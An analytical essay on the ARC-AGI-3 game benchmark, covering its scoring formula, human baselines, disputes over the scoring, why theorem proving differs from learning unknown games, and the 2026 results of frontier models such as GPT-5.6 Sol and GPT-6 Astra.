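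Each game has at least six levels. The first is easy and teaches the controls, and later levels combine what earlier ones introduced. The designers considered two games probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at least 50% shorter than two separate solutions combined. They also tested levels with software that pressed buttons at random, aiming for random play to complete a level less than once in 10,000 tries. They applied this limit less strictly to opening levels. In the public game LS20, random play completes the first level once in 355 tries.

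ARC-AGI-3 has 25 public games, 55 semi-private ones that the Foundation uses to test companies' models over the internet, and 55 fully private ones for its annual competition. It isn't clear which are hardest. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the private games as much more difficult than the public ones, but ARC Prize says in its current testing policy that the public games are harder than the semi-private ones. The policy is more recent and presumably draws on months of results, but given the disagreement, it is risky to assume that any figure for the public games also holds for the others.

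### Playing TU93

ARC Prize describes the public game TU93 as maze-like, with guards and moving patrols. A new player knows none of this and has to press keys to learn which object they move and where it can go.

One participant in the study by Liu and colleagues identified a green spot at the end of the maze as the goal before the 14th action, and reached it after the 23rd. The colour may have helped, despite the designers' rule about green. This was a simple form of goal-setting, because the participant chose a target by how the maze looked and only later saw that it was correct.

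The enemies make the maze harder. One player noticed that an enemy was following the player's path, and planned to lead it on a detour. The player never worked out how many moves the enemy lagged behind, but didn't need to. Half of the 144 completed games in the study included a rough description of this kind. Another player decided it was possible to approach and eat the enemies, tried it, and removed them from the maze.

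Patrols require more precise timing. An AI agent playing TU93 recorded one patrol's route as rows 16, 22, 28, 34 and 40 of the grid. The patrol takes four steps down and four back, so it returns to the same place every eight moves, and a player can plan a route that avoids it.

People who finish these games make many mistakes along the way. Liu and colleagues counted 1,002 failed attempts at a goal or subgoal in the 144 completed games, and players recovered from 916 of them. The average completed game took about 950 actions, although the researchers had asked players to talk in detail and not to hurry.

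### From actions to a score

The ARC-AGI-3 score is called Relative Human Action Efficiency, or RHAE, and it compares an agent's number of actions with a human baseline. Suppose the baseline for a level is h actions and the agent takes a. In a game with n levels, of which the agent completes the first k, the rules are:

```
level score S = the smaller of 1.15 and (h / a)²
                (0 if the agent does not complete the level)

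game score  E = the smaller of
                (1 + 2 + ... + k) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
                and
                (1×S1 + 2×S2 + ... + n×Sn) / (1 + 2 + ... + n)
```

The total score is the average of E over all the games. Later levels have more weight because they require fuller understanding and because an agent might get through the first by luck.

Suppose an agent attempts five levels. It matches the human action count on levels 1 and 2, takes twice as many actions on levels 3 and 4, and fails level 5.

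| Level | Weight | Human baseline | Agent's actions | Level score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 20 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 4 | 40 | 80 | 0.25 | 1 |
| 5 | 5 | 50 | not completed | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 4.75 and the weights to 15, so the agent scores about 32% after finishing four of the five levels. It would have scored 43% without the squaring, and 67% if only completion mattered and the weights stayed the same.

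That 67%, or 10/15, is also the most any agent can score in this game without finishing level 5. An agent fast enough to earn 1.15 on each of the first four levels would have a weighted average of 77%, but the rules would reduce it to 67%.

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper is inconsistent about the maximum score for a single level. In the version dated 20 April 2026, the printed formula squares the cap along with the ratio, which would allow a level score of 132.25%, but the text gives a maximum of 115%. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, the current statement of the rules, also sets the maximum at 115%. The difference could affect the score of an agent that plays unevenly. For example, an agent that takes half the human count on levels 1 to 4 and twice the human count on level 5 scores 85% under the current rules, but would score 96.5% under the printed formula.

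The Foundation also stops an agent that has used five times the human baseline on a level, because testing a leading model on all the games can cost tens of thousands of dollars. This cut-off could lower scores a great deal, since an agent has to finish one level to reach the next. An agent that took six times the human baseline on level 1 of a five-level game and then matched people on the other four would score 94% without the cut-off and 0% with it. The paper describes the effect on scores as negligible because a level that takes five times the human baseline earns only 1/25, or 4%. That is right about the level itself but leaves out the later levels the agent never reaches.

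This pattern is plausible, though how often it occurs is unclear. ARC Prize said in September that once a leading model has learned a game's mechanics, it generally plays about as efficiently as people do. The cut-off would most heavily penalise a model that learned the mechanics slowly and then played well.

### Who the humans were

The Foundation recruited members of the public for 90-minute sessions at a test centre in San Francisco. It paid each person $115 to $140 for attending, plus $5 for every game they finished. Staff did not mention ARC Prize or AI. They told players which controls each game used and gave them the same short prompt that the models receive.

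Players had one attempt at each game and had never seen it. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* explains that later runs would measure memorisation as well as learning. Players could restart the level they were on but couldn't return to earlier ones. Staff asked them to wrap up after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30.

The paper reports 486 participants, who made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games, while the Foundation's own post about the study gives 458. The median attempt lasted 7.4 minutes. About ten people tried each game, and a game could enter the benchmark if at least two of them, working independently, finished every level. Developers watched replays of the games that missed this standard to see where people got stuck, then revised the games.

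To set the baseline for a level, the Foundation takes the median number of actions among the people who completed it. With an even number of people, it takes the higher of the two middle counts, so if four people complete a level, the baseline is the third-lowest count.

At launch, ARC Prize announced that "Humans score 100%." Each game was solved by at least two people, and an agent that matches the baseline on every level scores 100%. But a typical tester tried about nine games in a session, so the 100% does not describe one person solving all 135.

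The average person scores well below 100%. In ARC Prize's published results for the 25 public games, people finished every level in 145 of 342 plays, or 42%. All ten people who tried R11L finished it, but only two of 14 finished BP35 and two of 12 finished SP80. OpenAI estimated from the gameplay logs that the average tester would have an RHAE of 48% on the public set.

Requiring only two solvers is also lenient. If only one person in ten could finish a game, the chance of a group of ten including at least two solvers would be 1 − 0.9^10 − 10 × 0.1 × 0.9^9, or about 26%. With 414 candidates, a few games that hard could easily have got through. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* discussed a similar weakness in the previous benchmark and tried to explain why only two to five people out of nine had found an intended solution.

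However, 42% probably understates what people can do. The $5 bonus gave players a reason to abandon a hard game and look for an easier one, and the Foundation excluded a few people who did so blatantly. The median unsuccessful attempt lasted only 5.9 minutes. Many of those players might have finished if they had played for the full 20 minutes.

These figures support reading "fails" in premise 2 as "fails nearly all the games", because a system that finishes half of them does about as well as the people in the test centre.

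### Disputes over the scoring

The original baseline was stricter. When the benchmark came out in March, scoring 100% on a level meant matching the second-best of about ten players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reported, and no level could score above 100%. ARC Prize switched the baseline to the median and raised the maximum level score on 14 April, according to its *ARC-AGI Toolkit Changelog* (2026).

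The Foundation gave two reasons for the changes. In at least one level, players had to make an early choice blindly that could rule out the lowest possible count, so the second-best player's result was partly luck. Also, a player who comfortably beat the baseline on every level but one still scored below 100%. The changes raised scores by only about half a percentage point.

They didn't satisfy everyone. *momom2's shortform*, a forum post about the revised paper, called the contrast between human and AI scores "basically p-hacking", which means adjusting an analysis until it gives the desired result. One complaint was that the baseline includes only people who succeeded. This is correct, and it matters most on the hardest levels. Only two people completed the last level of SP80, so the baseline is the slower of those two, and the ten who never got that far have no effect on it. AI is compared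 with the typical person who solved the level, a higher standard than the typical person. The accusation of p-hacking still seems too strong, because the Foundation publishes its rules and has released the human records for the public games, and anyone can recalculate the scores.

The squaring is meant to avoid rewarding trial and error. Before the launch, the Foundation ran a small competition on early versions of the games, and the top two entries both searched through as many actions as they could to find something that worked. The winner used a neural network to predict which actions would change the picture. Chollet and his colleagues thought that giving half marks for taking twice as many actions as a human would be too generous. They adapted a measure from robotics that gives a robot credit for reaching its destination and for taking a short path.

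momom2 objects that the result is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether an agent matches the best human. The numbers are less drastic than that. An agent that takes 10% more actions than the baseline scores 83% on the level, and one that takes 50% more scores 44%. A more serious problem is that one score can describe very different performances. An agent scores 25% if it finishes every level of every game at twice the human count. It also scores 25% if it plays a quarter of the games perfectly and gets nowhere in the others. For the question behind premise 2, these are almost opposite results, and only the level-by-level records can separate them.

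The leading models scored below 1% at launch, so they must have failed to finish most of the levels. Squaring alone could not produce scores that low, because the cut-off means a completed level earns at least 4%, and an agent that finished every level would therefore score at least 4% overall.

RHAE also measures efficiency by actions alone. The paper calls this an "opinionated decision" and defends it on the grounds that fewer actions mean less data and less risk. But extra thinking doesn't lower the score, however much it costs. Astra's best run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 per game, whereas the Foundation paid its testers roughly $13 per game before bonuses. A count of actions also doesn't show how a player reached a solution. *Beyond Answers, Traces, and Efficiency* (2026) suggests also examining human play for strategies, failures and moments of revision.

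Other critics blamed the models' low scores on the missing instructions and the bare harness. Chollet replied, according to The Decoder, that general intelligence means facing a new task and solving it independently, so if ordinary people can manage without instructions or special tools, a machine with general intelligence should too. This is a fair reply to anyone who wants to tell the models the goal, since discovering it is part of the test. It is less convincing as a defence of the scoring rule because, as OpenAI pointed out, the models don't know that their actions count against them. The human testers' bonus also depended on finishing rather than on using few actions, so people had no obvious advantage, but telling both groups that actions count would remove the doubt without revealing anything about the games.

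People also look at a picture, while the models receive the grid as text. The Foundation answers this objection with an experiment using Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and a harness built at Duke University. On a variant of the game TR87, the model scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it, so the text format can't have made the game unplayable. On BP35 it scored 0% either way. The paper concludes that hand-built harnesses work on games their builders have seen but not on others. TR87 may be a counterexample, however, because the paper names LS20, FT09 and VC33 as the games for which the researchers built their harnesses. If they hadn't seen TR87, the harness worked on at least one new game.

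At launch, the Foundation did not allow special harnesses for official scores. It now allows harnesses like the one Astra used to score 99.9%, and labels those results separately.

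## Why proving a theorem and learning an unknown game are different problems

In Premise 1, a hypothetical machine surpasses mathematicians at proof but fails at games that ordinary people can play. This is realistic only if the two tasks require different abilities, so that developers could produce one without the other.

| | Proving a theorem in Lean | Learning an ARC-AGI-3 game |
|---|---|---|
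| Information at the start | Axioms, definitions and an exact statement | One picture and a list of available controls |
| Goal | The statement to prove | "Win", with no account of what winning is |
| Verifier | Checks every step | Reports a finished level, but not whether the player understood it |
| Cost of a failed attempt | Computing time | Actions, and in some games a life |
| Memory | A prover can derive a forgotten result again | A player has to act again to recover a forgotten observation |
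| Relevant training text | Centuries of mathematics | Nothing about this game, a great deal about others |

Lean rejects a proof that contains a false step, even if the conclusion is true. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification to Solve ARC-AGI-3?* (2026) points out that there is generally no complete verifier for a player's model of an unknown environment. One wrong prediction refutes the model, but correct predictions, however many, don't establish what will happen in a situation the player hasn't met. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* gives an example from the game KA59. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 finished the first level in 37 actions while relying on the false hypothesis that a click teleported its character. The second level required pushing and matching shapes, and Opus 4.7 never recovered from its mistake.

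Failed attempts also have different consequences. A bad proof leaves the theorem unchanged, so thousands of agents can fail at once and lose only computing time. An action in a game, however, changes the state of the game. In LS20, for instance, the player has three lives. Some games have an undo button, but pressing it is another action.

Memory also matters more in a game, because a prover can derive a lost lemma again from the axioms, while a player that loses the record of move 10 may have no way to reconstruct it. According to OpenAI, the official harness in July dropped the oldest messages once the record of a game passed 175,000 characters. A 64 by 64 grid takes at least 4,096 characters, so the model had access to at most 42 grids at a time.

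### Computation and information

If a statement follows from a set of axioms, computation alone is enough to find a proof of it. The string-checking program in the first section would eventually find one without any outside information, though it would run forever on a statement that has no proof. But a player cannot learn what the buttons of an unknown game do without observing the game or being told, however much computation they use.

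Suppose two games respond identically to everything a player has done so far. On the next move, the left key wins the first game and loses the second, while the right key does the opposite. The player has had the same observations in both games, so it can't work out which one it is playing, however long it thinks. If it always makes the same choice given the same observations, it loses one of the games. If it chooses at random and presses left with probability p, it wins the first game with probability p and the second with probability at most 1 − p.

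The difference comes from what the player receives and has little to do with mathematics. The ARC-AGI-3 games are Python programs. A system that had the code could work out a winning sequence of actions without playing, and its problem would be much like finding a proof. The *ARC-AGI-3* paper describes how the Foundation does something similar when it checks new levels. Its software starts from the opening position, tries each available action, and maps the positions that a player can reach. For small levels, it can then calculate the exact chance that random play will succeed.

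An unfamiliar game therefore combines two problems. The player must discover the rules, which requires information, and plan a route under those rules, which requires only computation. For each level, the Foundation estimates how many actions even the best first-time player used to explore. It takes the fewest actions anyone used on a first attempt and subtracts roughly the fewest that a player who fully understood the level would need.

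Mathematicians also explore when they try a lemma, discover that it is false, and learn from the failure. What they learn already followed from their axioms, so a faster thinker could have learned it sooner. But a player of an unknown game can't learn what an untried button does just by thinking faster if everything it has seen is compatible with several effects.

### A lock with five buttons

A combination lock shows how many attempts a problem can take when information is missing. The lock has five buttons and opens after the right sequence of six presses, so there are 5⁶ = 15,625 possible codes. It gives no sign of progress, and after the sixth press it either opens or resets.

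If every code is equally likely to be right, the best strategy is to try the codes in any order without repeating one. The right code is equally likely to be anywhere in that order, so the average number of tries is (15,625 + 1) / 2 = 7,813, even for a machine that can prove the Riemann hypothesis.

Each failure reveals very little. Identifying one code among 15,625 takes about 13.9 bits, where a bit is the information in the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The first try supplies about a thousandth of a bit on average, because the player is almost certain beforehand that it will fail.

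Researchers in reinforcement learning have proved general results of this kind, called lower bounds, on the least experience that any learner will need. *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) uses almost the same lock. The learner has A possible actions at each step and sees the same dummy picture until step m, when it finds out whether it has won. The paper proves that the learner needs on the order of A^(m−1) tries. With five actions and seven steps (six presses and then the result), that is 15,625 again.

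*Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026) derives a bound for a learner that plays the same environment many times and tries to improve. It measures regret, which is the total reward the learner misses by not playing perfectly from the start. For K rounds of H steps each, with A actions, the regret in the worst case is at least of the order of

```
the smaller of   √(H³ × A × K)   and   H × K
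```

even when the environment has only two states. In a long run the average loss per round shrinks in proportion to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds. The bound covers every possible learning method, and computing power does not appear in it. But it concerns environments with an element of chance. The ARC-AGI-3 games are deterministic, so the lock is a closer model of them.

Both bounds describe the worst case. They show that for any learner there is some environment it will learn slowly, but not how common such environments are. One example is a lock with an arbitrary code, which would make a bad game.

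### Why people can solve the games

Pressing buttons at random is about as unlikely to solve most ARC-AGI-3 levels as it is to open the lock, yet people finish many of the games in minutes. They learn far more from each action than they would from each attempt at the lock, and they start with useful expectations.

Better feedback would make the lock much easier to open. If it reset as soon as the player pressed a wrong button, instead of after the sixth press, the player could find the code one position at a time. The player would make between zero and four wrong presses at each position, or two on average. Over six positions, that is an average of 12 failed tries before the one that opens the lock. The player would never need more than 25 tries, although there would still be 15,625 possible codes.

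However, the player has to use this feedback. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes a lock with two actions, where the good one leads to the next state and the bad one ends the round. A player who ignores the feedback and acts at random gets through 20 steps about once in a million rounds. With the same feedback, a player who remembers which action failed in each state needs at most 21 rounds.

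Remembering what failed in a given state helps only if the player can recognise that state when it recurs. *The Role of Environment Access in Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studies a harder version of the lock, in which the same state can produce many different pictures. If the learner starts with only a list of candidate strategies and has no good way to tell which pictures show the same state, the number of tries can again grow exponentially with the length of the code. People rarely have this trouble with a small game. When they see a red square move one cell to the left, they take it for the same square in a new place.

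The grid alone doesn't justify this expectation, because the old square might have vanished and a new one appeared. Expectations save a lot of work when they are right. Someone who believes that the lock's code uses at most two different buttons has 625 candidates to try instead of 15,625. They will need 313 tries on average if the belief is true, but if it is false, none of the 625 will open the lock.

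Some models lost games because of false beliefs like these. ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 and found that the models repeatedly mistook new games for old ones such as Tetris, Frogger and Sokoban. GPT-5.5 played LS20 as if it were Breakout, a game about hitting bricks with a ball, when the level was about combining keys. Its training text included a lot about games, which hurt its play here.

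More often, the models observed what an action did but drew no useful conclusion from it. In the game CD82, Opus 4.7 had identified by its fourth step that one control rotated a container, and by its sixth it had observed another control pour or dip paint. It never combined these into a plan to rotate the container and paint the target pattern.

The lock example is limited evidence for premise 1, because missing information holds back people as much as machines and so can't explain why a machine would fail a game that people solve. It does show that skill at deduction is not enough. A player also needs sensible expectations, a record of what it has seen, and a readiness to give up a theory that isn't working. None of these follows from the axioms of mathematics. A developer could train an excellent prover without giving it the right expectations about games, which makes premise 1 plausible.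 Premise 1 is still not certain, because choosing the most informative next action is itself a problem that a strong reasoner might handle very well once it has reasonable expectations.

### Domain knowledge and exact feedback

The *ARC-AGI-3* paper argues more specifically that reasoning models can automate work in any domain if the underlying language model contains enough knowledge about it and the domain provides an exact measure of whether an answer is correct. The Foundation calls domains with such a measure "verifiable domains".

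As stated, this claim gives only sufficient conditions for models to succeed. The paper then infers that these models' reasoning ability is tied to their knowledge, while human reasoning is not. That doesn't follow, because models might also succeed where one of these conditions is missing. The inference requires the stronger claim that models fail without domain knowledge. In March, their scores of below 1% on the new games were good evidence for that claim.

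By September those scores were out of date. GPT-6 Astra reached 99.9% on games the Foundation had kept private. ARC Prize reported that, at its maximum reasoning setting, the model used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels and 51.7% fewer per level on average. Before launch, the Foundation had thought an AI system might need substantially more actions than a person, even in games it solved.

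A defender of the stronger claim can reply that the games are a verifiable domain after all, because the software reports each completed level without error. A developer could therefore train a model on thousands of similar games, much as others use Lean to train provers. If Astra had such training, it had knowledge of the domain, and its success fits the claim.

Outsiders can't tell whether this happened. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus (2026) called it disappointing that so little is known about how the system works. He was impressed by the results but suspected that Astra would do best in verifiable domains and run into many problems with open-ended real-world tasks. That prediction is reasonable, but ARC-AGI-3 can't test it because its games all have definite goals.

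The reply makes the claim untestable if success at a game is enough to show that a model must have known the domain, because no result could then count against it. Testing the claim requires a way to measure domain knowledge that doesn't depend on the score, and the paper doesn't provide one.

Astra's scores also depended on how full a record the harness kept, which the two conditions omit. With the minimal harness, Astra scored 17.5% at the low reasoning setting and 62.7% at the maximum. With the harness that kept a fuller record, it scored 96.7% even with the reasoning setting at "none". The model's training and the games' feedback were the same in both cases. More reasoning helped under the minimal harness but did not make up for the poorer record, as we should expect if a player cannot recover lost observations by thinking.

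The paper also overstates the contrast with people. A person who knows no number theory can't reason usefully about the zeta function. People do well at the games partly because nearly everyone has the core knowledge the games require. The March scores support a more modest claim, that people need less specific preparation than the models of early 2026 did.

According to Faisal, the Foundation emphasised in December that the Navier–Stokes and Riemann proofs relied on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely goal acquisition, planning, memory and exploration. A long proof plainly takes planning and memory, but it is more doubtful that these proofs took goal acquisition. A prover has to choose intermediate results to aim for, although mathematicians had stated both final goals long before.

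### Playing in text

Premise 1 describes a system that works only in text, and it might seem that such a system couldn't play a game on a screen at all. It can, because a picture made of coloured cells is easy to write as numbers. Here is an invented example, before and after the player presses a key:

```
0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
0 3 0 0 7 0        0 0 3 0 7 0
0 0 0 0 0 0        0 0 0 0 0 0
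```

Object 3 has moved one cell to the right. Without seeing colours, a reader can understand this change and guess, perhaps wrongly, that the player should try to bring object 3 to object 7. ARC-AGI-3 uses the same kind of grid, with 4,096 cells. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) used such grids to get leading models through nearly all the public games.

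A text-only system would score zero on a test that consists of photographs and allows no substitute, because it would never receive the questions. The score would not show whether it could have answered them. Similarly, a blind chess player can't use a printed diagram but can play perfectly well if someone reads out the position.

An evaluator can tell exclusion from inability by changing only the format. If the system then succeeds, the old format had excluded it, and if it still fails, that is some evidence of inability. But the new format mustn't solve part of the game for the player. The description "A key lies in front of a locked door" divides the picture into objects and nearly gives away the goal. A grid of numbers avoids this, but it can make the task harder because in text a cell and the one directly below it are at least 64 characters apart. Opus 4.6 succeeded on TR87 with the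 Duke harness, so this difficulty doesn't always prevent success.

Some translations are also impractical. A colour photograph with a million pixels translates to a list of three million numbers. A system that could do little with that list might do well with the photograph if it had a component for processing images, so a text-only system's failure on such a test may remain hard to interpret.

In the first section's argument, premise 2 would be false if "fails" included people or machines that can't perceive the game in the format provided, because a blind person who can't play a video game doesn't lack general intelligence. Premise 1 must therefore be about a system that receives every frame in a form it can process and still can't learn the game. The phrase "only in text" adds very little to that premise, and it doesn't fit the leading models of 2026, which can also process images. According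 to OpenAI's July post, GPT-5.6 Sol finished Pokémon FireRed through a harness that used only vision.

### The case for starting from proof

Several computer scientists have designed very general machines around proof. If one of these designs could work without interaction, the difference between proving theorems and learning unknown games would matter much less.

In 2002, Marcus Hutter published an algorithm that he described as the fastest and shortest for all well-defined problems. Its user supplies a program that solves some problem correctly, perhaps very slowly. The algorithm then does three things at once: it searches all possible proofs for any showing that another program always gives the same answers and finishes within a certain time, it works out which of the programs found so far has the best time limit for the given input, and it runs that program. Hutter proved that the algorithm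 is slower than the fastest program with such a proof by a factor of only about five, plus some extra terms. One of these is the time it takes to find the proof, which could exceed the age of the universe, so nobody uses the algorithm in practice. The result is still remarkable in principle, because apart from this overhead, a proof search matches the best provable method for every well-defined problem.

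An unknown game isn't a well-defined problem in this sense, because without the game's code the user can't supply a correct program for solving it. If the user had the code, they could write a slow program that searches for a winning sequence, and Hutter's algorithm would look for a faster one. Hutter dealt with unknown environments in a separate theory, built around an ideal agent called AIXI. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its observations so far, gives more weight to simpler ones, and picks the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI is uncomputable, but a version with limits on time and program length uses proof search to select the programs that guide it. That version still has to act and observe step by step.

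Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, which he first described in 2003, combines theorem proving with action. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving method and a set of axioms that describe its hardware and software, what is known about its environment, and the reward it is supposed to maximise. While the machine works, another part of it searches for a proof that a particular change to its code would bring more expected reward than continuing to search. When it finds such a proof, it makes the change. It can rewrite any part of itself, including the part that searches for proofs.

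Suppose this machine faces the five-button lock, and its axioms state that there are 15,625 equally likely codes and that opening the lock sooner is better. It might prove that it should never try the same code twice, and rewrite itself accordingly. But it couldn't prove which code is right, so it would still need 7,813 tries on average. To allow for this, Schmidhuber's design includes an instruction that turns the current contents of the machine's memory, including its latest observations, into theorems that later proofs can use. The machine learns facts about the world by acting, and uses proofs to decide what to do with them. If its starting axioms describe the environment wrongly, it may prove that a bad change to itself is a good one.

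Christian Szegedy made the most practical of these proposals in *A Promising Path Towards Autoformalization and General Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Autoformalization means having a machine translate mathematics from ordinary language into a form that a program can check. Szegedy expected reasoning and translation to improve each other, because a better reasoner can fill in larger gaps in an informal proof, and a better translator produces more formal statements for the reasoner to practise on.

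Szegedy links mathematics to general intelligence by arguing, roughly, that anything people can specify precisely counts as mathematics, including computer programs and physical models. Reasoning about mathematics is therefore reasoning about anything precise. In his view, a system that is good in only one area of mathematics might be narrow, but one that could learn to reason in virtually any area would convincingly demonstrate artificial general intelligence. In a 2019 draft of the paper, he predicted that machines would surpass humans in general reasoning within the next decade, and that the best way to get there was to build a superhuman mathematician first.

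His predictions about mathematics have held up well. Machines formalized Fermat's Last Theorem and the classification of finite simple groups three years before the end of the decade he had allowed. He also expected mathematicians to move from solving puzzles towards posing questions and giving direction, which fairly describes what people contributed to some of the results of 2026.

The argument is weaker when it moves from mathematics to everything else. Szegedy thought that such a system could probably learn to cope with any scientific discipline "once they are formalized precisely". In an unfamiliar game, meeting that condition is most of the difficulty. The rules are precise, but the player doesn't have them. Autoformalization wouldn't produce them, because it starts from a text, and nobody has written one about the game. Szegedy seems to have seen part of this, since he wrote about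 building the reasoning engine into applications that combine reasoning with perception. But perception wouldn't be enough in a game where nothing happens until the player acts.

If a system does get the observations, however, skill at formalizing looks extremely useful. Astra kept notes on its games in its own algebraic shorthand, with entries such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2" for a planned series of moves. In a separate test, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For the maze game TU93, it wrote one program to find routes, a second for combat, a third for patrols, and a fourth that compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. The first three are close to the work Szegedy had in mind, which is reasoning from a precise description, while the fourth tested whether the description was true of the game.

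## The 2026 test case: an open conjecture proved, simple games failed

In July 2026, GPT-5.6 Sol looked like the machine in premise 1. OpenAI published the model's proof of the cycle double cover conjecture on 10 July, the day it made the model fully public, and ARC Prize lists the model's 7.8% score on ARC-AGI-3 under 9 July. Both results are real, but the model achieved them under very different conditions, and by September OpenAI's next model had scored 99.9% on the same games. The July results therefore need careful interpretation.

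### The conjecture and the proof

A graph here is a set of dots with lines joining some of them, and a cycle is a loop that follows the lines back to where it started. The conjecture is that almost any graph has a collection of cycles such that every line belongs to exactly two of them.

The corners and edges of a triangular pyramid make a simple example. The border of each of the four faces is a loop, and each of the six edges lies between two faces, so it belongs to exactly two loops. The same method works for any graph that can be drawn on paper without crossing lines, as long as no line is the only link between two parts of the graph. The conjecture excludes graphs with such a line, because a loop that crossed it would have no way back. The hard cases are graphs that can't be drawn without crossings. Several mathematicians proposed the conjecture in the 1970s, and others later proved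 it for particular kinds of graph, but never in general.

Scientific American reports that, according to the machine's proof, no more than eight loops are needed to cover any eligible graph. This can't be literally true, because a graph made of nine separate triangles needs 18 loops. The eight must be groups of loops, where loops in the same group share no lines. Graph theorists often call such a group a "cycle".

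OpenAI also published its prompt, in which it told the model to divide the work among up to 64 parallel agents, not to dismiss the problem as unsolved, and to spend at least eight hours before considering giving up. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, said most of the prompt was there to make the model put in the effort.

The proof is short, which surprised Noga Alon of Princeton University, and contains few new ideas. It combines methods that people had already tried and gets a little more out of them. Sutherland suspects that a reputation for difficulty can keep mathematicians away from a problem that is easier than it seems. Although nobody else had found the proof in about 50 years, this makes it weaker evidence of superhuman reasoning than the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results that followed.

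Sol had much less to work with in the games than in the proof. Under *ARC-AGI-3*'s official conditions, a single copy of the model chose one action at a time. The Foundation supplied no tools, and its prompt did not encourage persistence. Comparing the 7.8% score with the proof therefore means comparing one agent with a team of up to 64.

The score was very low. In a six-level game, an agent earns 4.8% for matching people on the first level and 14.3% for matching them on the first two. An agent would average about 8% if it matched people on the first level of every such game and on the second level in a third of them.

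Trouble with coloured grids is unlikely to be the reason. ARC Prize reports that the same model scored 97.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 92.5% on ARC-AGI-2. The puzzles in both also consist of coloured grids, but they are static, with nothing to explore and very little to remember.

### How the models before Sol lost

ARC Prize reviewed 160 replays from the two leading models that came before Sol: GPT-5.5, which had scored 0.43% on the semi-private games, and Claude Opus 4.7, which had scored 0.18%. For each public game, ARC Prize wrote out a winning strategy, had coding agents compare the model's recorded reasoning with it, and checked the findings by hand.

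The models usually identified what an action did but misunderstood the game. In CN04, Opus 4.7 had correctly discovered by step 23 that it could rotate a piece and then place it. It then assumed that the aim was to make whole shapes overlap, and by step 60 it was relying on a nonexistent sign of progress in the top row. It scored 0%. GPT-5.5, which had mistaken LS20 for Breakout, approached CD82, the game about dipping a container in paint, as if it were a falling-sand game or Flood-It, a puzzle about spreading one colour across a board.

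Finishing a level didn't always help with the next one. In AR25, Opus 4.7 had identified by step 4 that movements were mirrored, and it completed the first level. On the second level, at step 227, it identified the new rule it needed, which was that it could move the axis of the mirror. But it then added false rules about punching holes, and scored 0.15% for the game.

GPT-5.5 also identified the mirror in AR25, but its guesses about the type of game kept shifting between Tetris, Frogger, Pong and the Tower of Hanoi. In KA59 it correctly identified two target outlines and a second character it could switch to, but never settled on a plan that used them. According to ARC Prize, Opus 4.7 compressed its observations into a confident but wrong theory, while GPT-5.5 had trouble compressing its own at all.

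The difference matters for deciding whether the models lacked an ability or only a memory. GPT-5.5 behaved as one would expect of a player that forgets its reasoning after every move and has to interpret the screen again. Opus 4.7 had the opposite problem in KA59. It carried its false theory about clicking from the first level into the second and never gave it up, so a better memory would not obviously have helped.

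GPT-5.5 did not return its reasoning in the ordinary tests, so ARC Prize studied separate runs that pushed it to describe its thinking more explicitly. Those runs may not show exactly why it scored 0.43% in the ordinary tests.

### What two settings changed

When OpenAI's staff examined Sol's games, they also found that it spent a long time on each action and made little progress. They attributed much of this to the official harness, which left Sol with a shortened record of its moves and brief notes, but none of the reasoning behind them.

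OpenAI ran the public games again with two settings that it already used in ChatGPT and in its coding tool, Codex. Retained reasoning keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. Compaction replaces an overlong history with a summary instead of cutting off the beginning. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much output. It finished all six levels of one game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

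This is good evidence that the harness understated Sol's ability. The model and the games were the same in both runs, and neither setting contains any information about the games. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but any customer can turn on the same settings and repeat the test.

It also weakens the July case for premise 1. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester, who can remember their earlier reasoning, would score 48% on these games. Sol reached about four-fifths of that score when its reasoning was retained, so it did not fail nearly all the puzzles.

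OpenAI's result was less convincing as a victory over Anthropic. The Decoder reported that Sol's 38.3% beat the 30.2% Claude Opus 5 had scored a few days earlier, but Sol's score came from the public games and Opus 5's from the semi-private ones. Under the official harness, Sol's semi-private score was 59% of its public score. If that ratio also held with the new settings, Sol would have scored about 22% on the semi-private games, though this is only a rough guess. The Decoder also noted that it was unclear whether ARC Prize had tested Sol through an older interface without features that Claude's already had. If so, Opus 5's lead under the official harness was partly unfair.

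### Why scores on the public games are weak evidence

Other harnesses raised scores much further. The Duke harness lets a model run Python code on the record of its own moves, so it can look up the few facts it needs without rereading thousands of cells. With this harness, Claude Opus 4.6 rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of TR87 but stayed at 0% on BP35. The Foundation took this contrast as evidence that such harnesses don't transfer to unseen games, but the two games also differ in difficulty. According to ARC Prize, half of the 12 people who tried TR87 finished it. Most of the people who tested BP35 did not finish it, so the harness may have failed there because the game is hard.

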